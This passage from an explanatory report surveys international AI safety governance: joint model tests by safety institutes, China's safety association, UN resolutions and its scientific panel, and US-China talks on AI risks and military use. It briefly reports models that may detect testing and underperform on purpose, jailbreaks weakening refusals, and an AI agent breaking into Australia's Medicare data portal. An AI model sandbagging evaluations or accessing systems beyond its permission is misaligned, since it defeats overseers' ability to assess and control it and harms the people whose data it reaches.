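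- **November 2024.** The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. This was a pilot to see how well different institutes could run the same tests.
- **Early 2025.** Members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. They measured whether the models refused harmful requests, such as requests for help with crime or for private information. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and they held up worst against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. AI graders also made enough mistakes that people had to check their scores.
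- **July 2025.** Members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive data, fraud and cyber risks. The main purpose was to learn how to test agents, because settings such as the number of attempts allowed can change the result.

These three exercises are the closest that governments in the summit process have come to a shared standard in the strict sense, because several laboratories followed a common procedure and compared results. They still fell short of what ministers had described in Seoul, since none tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or produced a threshold. Members also had no duty to use the method again.

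The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. American support had become less certain by then. The United States had committed $11 million to the network, but $3.8 million of that was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration has largely dismantled, according to Singer and colleagues. The American institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the center receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

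China was not a founding member of the network and did not take part in the exercises, even the one that covered Mandarin. It had no national institute that could have joined when the network was formed.

### China's own institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in Paris in February 2025, at a side event of the summit. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, described it as China's equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes. The most detailed account, a study by Singer and colleagues, draws on interviews with dozens of people and describes the association as of June 2025.

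They trace it to a small group of well-connected Chinese experts who had followed the creation of the British and American institutes. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", but did not say which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete for the role, and some put up websites presenting themselves as the national institute. The eventual solution was a coalition, so the government did not have to choose between them. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

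The bodies that Singer and colleagues place in the association include:

- Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number it uses
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research centre with government backing
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both tied to the industry ministry.

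The association's main job was to represent China in talks abroad, and it could also advise the government. It did not test models itself, and it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had over 100 full-time staff. Three of the association's members evaluate models, sometimes for dangers such as helping users make hazardous chemicals, but the quality of that work is not always clear. Fu said the association had government support, but its exact relationship to the state is uncertain. Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

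At the launch, the association circulated a proposal that goes further on catastrophic risk than the Chinese government's texts of the time. It calls for scientific agreement on "red lines" and for the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. The English version also calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version mentions only early warning. The difference may just be loose translation, but thresholds, unlike early warning alone, would require countries to agree on a measurement.

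The association and foreign institutes seem to have done very little joint work. Singer and colleagues report contacts with individual Chinese organisations instead. The British institute had approached some of them, and Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The United States has put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations, and this makes cooperation with American bodies harder.

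There has been more cooperation among researchers. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a municipal body, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a November 2026 World Internet Conference report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). Its contributors came from Chinese companies, universities and state research bodies, and from several European organisations. The report recommends that countries coordinate safety evaluations, so that the results are comparable, and ways of checking whether developers keep their commitments. It also recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment. Of the 24 countries it assessed, fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report does not represent the position of any government or institution.

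### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham returned to the concerns of Bletchley by proposing a new agreement on human control of AI. He wants leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States, to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, while Britain chairs the group. He cited a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute said current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The institute was highly uncertain but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

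10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. These are principles for now, but the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami in December. If those standards include test methods, the Compact could become more exact than any of the four summit declarations, though a G20 communiqué would still be only a political declaration.

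The British government would also have to win over the United States. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. According to Politico's reporting, summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, Burnham is likely to avoid any major move in Miami and begin private talks instead. One person familiar with the British discussions described the approach as close to a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that a smaller group might act first.

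China does not appear to have responded publicly to the Compact by early December. Its earlier statements suggest that it would accept the principle more easily than the venue. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reported that on 15 September China's foreign ministry called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", but also repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing it. The guardrail on independent experts may be harder for China to accept if those experts are foreign.

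Relations with Britain were also poor in the weeks before the announcement. On 4 November the ministry rejected a British warning about Chinese hacking with AI. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said such claims would damage Britain's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety, and that new rules on AI and cybersecurity should be made under the UN, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

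## What has the United Nations agreed, and what part did China play?

China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted a resolution on AI led by the United States, and in July it adopted one led by China. In September it adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital cooperation that led to a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting on AI governance. China supported all of these but proposed only the July resolution, and none of them names a technical standard.

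### The two resolutions of 2024

On 11 March, the draft of the American resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), listed 55 sponsors, not including China. The Assembly adopted it without a vote ten days later. By then it had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The American representative said her country had worked with more than 120 others on the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

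Much of the resolution is about helping developing countries use AI. On safety, the Assembly encouraged states to promote:

- "internationally interoperable" ways to identify, test for and reduce risks before anyone deploys a system
- reporting of vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents by users and outsiders
- tools such as watermarks that show where content came from
- interoperable standards for training and testing AI, to protect people from discrimination, misuse and other harm.

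These are reasonable headings for a set of standards, but the resolution does not set any standards under them. It refers to "the standard of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", although no such standard existed. It defines these systems by qualities such as "human-centric", "reliable" and "ethical", which a laboratory could not test for without much more work. The resolution also does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, although many of its sponsors had warned about problems of control at Bletchley four months earlier.

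China's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), followed on 1 July. China held four rounds of consultations on it, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). It attracted more than 140 sponsors, the United States supported it, and the Assembly adopted it, again without a vote. It asks states, particularly richer ones, to help developing countries with training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and AI capacity-building centres. Any transfer of technology is to be "on mutually agreed terms", so no company or government has to share its technology. The resolution does not use the word "standard" and mentions testing only in a list of the stages of an AI system's life.

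China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, described the two resolutions as complementary and thanked the United States for its positive role. But he also attacked a proposed US Treasury rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said the American measures did not foster the "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" that China's resolution calls for.

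That phrase is also in the American draft of March, although it looks like a Chinese addition. Both texts also include the pledge to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides". The March text had already been negotiated with many countries, so it isn't clear which government first asked for either phrase. This makes it hard to measure Chinese influence by looking for familiar Chinese themes in UN documents.

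### What a General Assembly resolution can do

Neither AI resolution is binding. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can generally only recommend how states should behave, whereas the Security Council can make decisions that all members must carry out. Assembly resolutions can still contribute to customary international law, but only if states come to follow the same rule in practice and accept it as a legal duty. Such a rule would be difficult to build from these resolutions because the Assembly asked states to act "where appropriate" and in line with their own priorities.

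The Assembly has authority over the UN itself, so it can set the organisation's budget, create bodies and instruct the Secretary-General. A resolution's verbs usually show whether the Assembly is urging states to act or using its authority over the UN. In China's resolution, it "encourages" and "calls upon" states to act, but "requests" the Secretary-General to report on the challenges developing countries face in building AI capacity. When the Assembly later set up the panel and the yearly meeting, it used "establishes" and "decides", and both now exist.

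### From the Global Digital Compact to two new bodies

The UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Compact calls on standards bodies to work together on interoperable AI standards, but leaves the content of those standards to them. Its most concrete results on AI are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

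An advisory body set up by Secretary-General António Guterres recommended creating the Panel, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) traces the Dialogue to the same body. Guterres had announced plans for the body in July 2023, three months before China issued its Global AI Governance Initiative. Two Chinese experts, including Zeng Yi, later served on it in a personal capacity, so Chinese ideas could have influenced its work.

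Spain and Costa Rica then led several months of negotiations between governments over the details, as CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reported. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) by consensus on 26 August 2025.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Its job is to review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and publish a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It has no power to test a model or demand information from a developer. The Dialogue brings governments, companies and other groups together for up to two days a year. Its agenda includes safe AI, capacity-building, human rights and the compatibility of national approaches, but it was not set up to negotiate rules.

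Both bodies must limit their work to civilian AI. The Panel has interpreted this as ruling out even the study of chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military, although it can still study how terrorists or criminals might misuse the technology.

### Choosing the scientists

The Secretary-General picked the 40 names after an open call, and the Assembly then had to appoint them. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. China and the United States each got two members, the most the rules allow for any nationality.

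In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had insisted on a vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. China voted in favour, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

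The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the speeches. The United States objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both new bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". This was a tougher position than six months earlier, when it let the founding resolution pass by consensus. Donald Trump was president both times, so a change of administration does not explain the shift.

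China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Britain wanted the Panel's members to agree on rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish those rules. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it suspected the Russian member of a conflict of interest.

### What the Panel found

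The Panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. A comprehensive report is due in 2027. The preliminary report covers topics from farming to child safety, but its findings on measurement matter most for shared standards.

The Panel found no evaluation standards that are comparable across jurisdictions. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts see mostly the results developers choose to share. Some developers have begun to hold back models that cross a risk threshold, but they set those thresholds themselves and no outside party verifies them.

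The tests are also becoming less reliable. A model's training data may have included the answers, or its score may be so close to full marks that the test cannot distinguish it from a better model. Some models may detect that they are being tested, which would allow them to hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose. Governments that agreed on a common test today might therefore have to replace it fairly soon.

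The Panel also says that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, with clear expectations about when people should step in and whether they can reverse what an AI agent has done. It adds that putting a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve the outcome. So when Xi Jinping or Britain's prime minister calls for AI to stay under human control, there is no agreed way to check whether a given system meets that demand.

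Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found a similar gap among governments. Most of the 24 countries they studied had made reasonable progress in setting up institutions but were weaker on technical evaluation and verifying compliance.

The Panel's report carries some weight because its 40 members, including the Chinese and American ones, broadly agree with it. They accept, for instance, that the world lacks reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. But no member has to endorse every point, and their agreement does not bind their governments. The Panel also made no recommendations to governments. Its co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, argued that recommendations would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

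### The first Dialogue, in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Almost six times as many countries took part as at Bletchley. Guterres warned governments against letting the world "vibe-code" humanity's future. He also supports WAICO.

During the preparations, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, as Tanner and colleagues note, while most other groups put safety first. China's emphasis on development was therefore close to what governments in general wanted. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke on "Bridging AI Divides" and again called for the UN to be the main channel (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026)). The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption, economic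 growth and liberty. The EU stressed the need for credible, independent science and warned against a race to the bottom.

The main written outcome was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI has great promise for development, as long as countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
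- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would have disagreed with any of this before the meeting. The co-chairs mention "interoperable approaches" under the fourth heading, but none of the four headings includes a test method, a risk threshold or a system for reporting incidents. The summary is also weaker than a summit declaration in that the co-chairs wrote it and governments did not have to endorse it.

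The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must consult governments and try to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Members may also decide during that session whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue, and no meeting of the Dialogue is guaranteed after New York.

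### Which outcomes came from China?

| Outcome | Where the proposal came from | China's part | The United States' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | United States | Co-sponsored it | Led it |
| Resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | China | Led it | Supported it |
| Scientific Panel | The Secretary-General's advisory body | Voted for its members | Voted against its members |
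| Global Dialogue | The Secretary-General's advisory body | Took part and backed the UN as main channel | Took part at working level, after objecting to it |
| Group of Friends on capacity-building | China | Founded it with Zambia | None reported |

The Group of Friends, which Wang Yi proposed in September 2024, is the other outcome that can fairly be credited to China. Such groups are common at the UN. They let like-minded countries share information, organise events and coordinate their negotiating positions, but they cannot adopt rules even for their own members. China and Zambia also hosted a high-level meeting on capacity-building. UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* lists its aims as improving understanding of AI, bridging divides and sharing the benefits equally. Zambia was a useful partner because it had been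 among the first sponsors of the American resolution, and China wanted to avoid looking like the leader of a rival camp.

China can claim less credit for the Panel and the Dialogue. Its support probably helped, because opposition from a major power could have made the negotiations much harder. But the design came from the advisory body and from talks that Spain and Costa Rica led. China may have had more influence on emphasis, since capacity gaps come second on the Dialogue's list of topics, after safe AI. But many other countries sought the same emphasis. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that works closely with China at the UN, has consistently asked for a fair role in shaping AI governance.

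So the outcomes that China proposed are about development, while the UN's main contributions on safety came from elsewhere, with Chinese support.

### Does it help to include everyone?

Supporters of working through the UN think its broad membership gives it a legitimacy that smaller meetings lack. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sees the Dialogue as a response to growing imbalances of power, and welcomes the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs because it moved attention away from the usual Western governments. China makes a similar case. Fu called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". A more practical argument is that people everywhere use frontier models, and governments may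 be more willing to adopt a standard they had a say in.

Critics argue that a text everyone can accept will require little of anyone. Dark Reading's *UN Adopts Resolution for 'Secure, Trustworthy' AI* made this complaint about the American resolution, which repeats "safe, secure and trustworthy" 24 times without requiring anything. Some participants in an expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise found the Geneva talks abstract, though others saw them as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance. Frustration with general language extends beyond rich countries. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, asked for implementation, financing and measurable progress.

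Broad membership does seem to make specific standards harder to agree on, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, lists specific chemicals and allows international inspections. A conference of about 40 countries negotiated it before the rest of the world joined, which suggests that a treaty with broad membership may still need a small group to draft it. The negotiators also knew how to identify the chemicals they wanted to control. There is no equivalent way to identify what to control in AI yet, even within the smaller network of AI safety institutes.

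The bigger obstacle for the UN may be the United States, which has the most frontier developers and restated its opposition to global AI rules at the APEC summit in November 2026. China is not relying only on the UN. In September 2026 its foreign ministry described direct talks with Washington as an "important pathway" for AI governance, while still calling for the UN to play a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

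## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI, to set up a line for reporting AI incidents to each other, and to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people. A senior American official also says their presidents agreed that people must be involved in major military operations. All of these are political commitments, and most are only a sentence or two long. The two governments have not published a shared test method, risk threshold or definition.

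Most of what outsiders know comes from readouts, the summaries that governments issue after a meeting. Each government chooses what to include in its own, so a commitment that appears in both readouts is much better evidence of an agreement than a commitment that appears in just one.

### From Woodside to Busan, 2023 to 2025

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced systems and improve safety. China used more neutral terms, listing a government dialogue on AI among the outcomes.

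Officials needed six months to arrange the first meeting, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side. The head of the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, which may mean China saw the talks more as part of the wider relationship than as a technical exchange. In separate accounts, both sides called the discussion constructive but reported different complaints. The Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governance. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

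Biden and Xi reached one substantive agreement, in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments reported it. The two leaders also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but this rules out very little.

It was the first such statement between the two countries, and it began with an American request. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment about their own arsenals in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to match it. China also had its own reasons to agree, since human control is a theme of its Global AI Governance Initiative.

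AI safety then largely dropped off the agenda. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and was soon in a tariff war with China. When he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, the results were mostly about trade. NDTV's *Mismatch In US, China Statements After Xi-Trump Summit. A Breakdown* (2025) compared the two sides' accounts of rare earths, soybeans, fentanyl, tariffs and shipping, and found that they differed. For example, the White House said China would in effect lift export controls dating back to 2022, while China mentioned only the controls it had announced that month. Xi named AI as one of several promising fields for cooperation, but neither government announced a commitment on AI safety.

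### Washington, September 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Beijing summit set up boards on trade and investment. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the first two meetings together produced agreements to improve communication on AI risks, but the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel both date from September.

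Economic officials prepared the agreements. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI part of the talks in one sentence, without details. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, the officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of possible threats. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident reporting channel.

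Xi's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results, the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last evening, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. Both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a next exchange in the autumn, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

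The matching sentences suggest that officials negotiated the wording line by line, which makes this the two countries' firmest agreement on AI safety so far. It is still very short, and neither text lists the risks to be discussed, identifies the officials who will attend, or commits anyone to act on what they hear.

The American and Chinese texts use different names for the technology. According to the White House, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the American text refers to "SI" throughout. The Chinese text uses "AI" instead, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). When asked about this, China's foreign ministry did not adopt the American term, but said it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

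The two governments have not agreed on a name for the AI systems in question, let alone a definition. The disagreement over names is harmless as long as both governments mean the same thing. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the term didn't cover an ordinary coding agent. A shared definition would rule out that argument.

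The two governments also differed slightly on timing, with the White House promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promising it "in November 2026". Both called it the *next* exchange although they had only just established the Dialogue, so they were presumably counting the New York talks or the summit itself as the first.

Trump did not want the talks to lead to new rules. Before the summit he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, however, Xi said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. This was consistent with his July speech in Shanghai, so Trump was probably overstating how far the two sides agreed.

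### Did the Dialogue meet in November?

In a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a nonprofit in New York, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the Dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

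The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described is the closest thing to a technical standard that American officials have mentioned when discussing the talks. It could be useful even if neither side revealed its test questions. Testers could, for example, agree on how many attempts to allow a model and whether to switch off its safeguards first. But an exchange wouldn't oblige either country to change its own practices, and Bessent said he expected it, not that China had agreed to it.

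Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They had to cover trade and Taiwan as well as AI, and three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. China's readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention the Dialogue, the channel or the testing of models. *Доналд Тръмп*, an account in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, adds that Trump called for wider cooperation on farm goods, energy and AI.

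Neither government had announced a separate session of the Dialogue by early December, and none appears to have taken place. Both may regard the leaders' meeting as the promised exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had already read the September text that way. If so, they kept to the date, but an hour between two presidents seems unlikely to have included a serious comparison of test methods. Specialists may also have met in private. By comparison, the trade board, which the same Washington summit put into operation, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced this within a week.

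The two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what they call a relationship of "strategic stability". The plan could include a timetable and a list of participants for the Dialogue, but China did not say in its readout whether the plan will cover AI.

### "Joint guardrails"

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump told reporters that super intelligence might be "too super", and that he and Xi had agreed "to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He had been reluctant to add guardrails in September. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, noted that nobody had said what the guardrails would look like, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

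Trump's own accounts also varied in strength. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), he said only that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good. China has confirmed less than either version. Xi's sentence about coordinating against safety risks is consistent with joint guardrails but doesn't show that he agreed to any. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Communist Party-owned Global Times, attributed the idea to Trump and reported no Chinese commitment.

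According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, Trump told the APEC summit the same week that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people had to watch.

These positions may be compatible, since Trump could object to rules written by international bodies and still accept an arrangement he makes personally with Xi. He told reporters that the two countries were the only leading players and that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a trade economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want joint management of the risks while keeping its technological advantage. That fits both of Trump's statements fairly well. It also suggests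 that the guardrails may not include a duty to hold back a dangerous model, because such a duty would slow the leading country too. Trump has given no sign that he would accept one.

A purely bilateral arrangement would also be awkward for China, which has spent three years telling developing countries that everyone should have an equal say. China might avoid this problem by presenting talks with Washington as a complement to the UN, as its foreign ministry did in September.

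The G20 summit in Miami cannot have added anything yet, because it takes place on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December he told reporters only that China would be represented in some form, without saying by whom. The main topics are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). New technologies could include AI, but leaders are unlikely to announce new limits on it at a summit that puts deregulation first.

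### Military use

The most far-reaching claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. His wording shifts in the remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

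The first version would cover a single drone choosing a single target, while the last would cover only the launch of a large operation and would let AI run it once a general had approved it. Bessent did not say which version the presidents had agreed to, or what "major" meant.

VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. China's readout includes Xi's general call for human control but does not mention armed forces. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also issued a joint declaration that day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The declaration's four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials and nuclear war. In the last, the leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They did not mention AI, even in nuclear weapons, although China and the United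 States had agreed on wording about that two years earlier and could have asked Russia to join them. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

Bessent is a cabinet member who had just returned from the summit, so it seems likely that the presidents discussed the subject and that neither objected to the principle. But he had a reason to make the trip sound productive. Without a text, a Chinese officer can't know what Xi promised, and a later American government can't hold China to it.

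The 2024 nuclear statement is narrower but much firmer, because both governments published it and it concerns one identifiable decision. It also has a gap. Suppose an AI system interprets satellite data as a missile attack, and a president has eight minutes to respond. The president would still make the decision, as the statement requires, but the system would have largely determined what the president believed. The United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment in 2022, which covered every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision about nuclear weapons. China has accepted human control over the decision itself, but not this broader wording.

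The same problem is worse in conventional war, which involves far more decisions. An officer who has to approve 200 targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each, and will probably accept most of what the software recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to act faster than its adversaries. He thought commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless somebody clearly defined which decisions must stay with people. He also said there were still few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and that governments should develop them before they were needed.

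Other countries have tried to write down such limits at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The summits' texts are also political declarations.

| Text | United States | China | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Responsible use in general terms |
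| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Human involvement in the use of force and human control over nuclear weapons |
| Biden-Xi statement, Lima, November 2024 | Reported it | Reported it | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Human responsibility for weapons, chains of command, testing and training |
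| Trump-Xi understanding, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent's account only | No public confirmation | Human involvement in major operations |

Both countries accepted the least specific of the REAIM texts. China sent representatives to Seoul but would not endorse the blueprint. Two months later, it agreed with Biden on a narrower sentence about nuclear weapons, so it can't have objected to the whole idea of human control over nuclear use. It may have disliked the rest of the blueprint or preferred to deal with the United States directly. China has also not joined a separate declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023.

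The American position moved in the other direction. The United States signed in Seoul under Biden, but under Trump it declined to sign in A Coruña, where only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the difficulty there a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear their adversaries will not observe them.

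A promise between the two largest military powers in AI could in principle reduce that fear more than a declaration by 35 others. But each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping it, and a requirement for human involvement is very hard to check from outside. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer read a recommendation before approving it. The two armed forces could start with something easier, such as telling each other which decisions their own rules reserve for people.

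### What would the incident channel have to specify?

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The case is a good test of what a US-China channel needs, because the incident was small, nobody appears to have intended it, and the government didn't learn of it for about three months. Such a channel would not have helped Australia itself, which isn't part of it.

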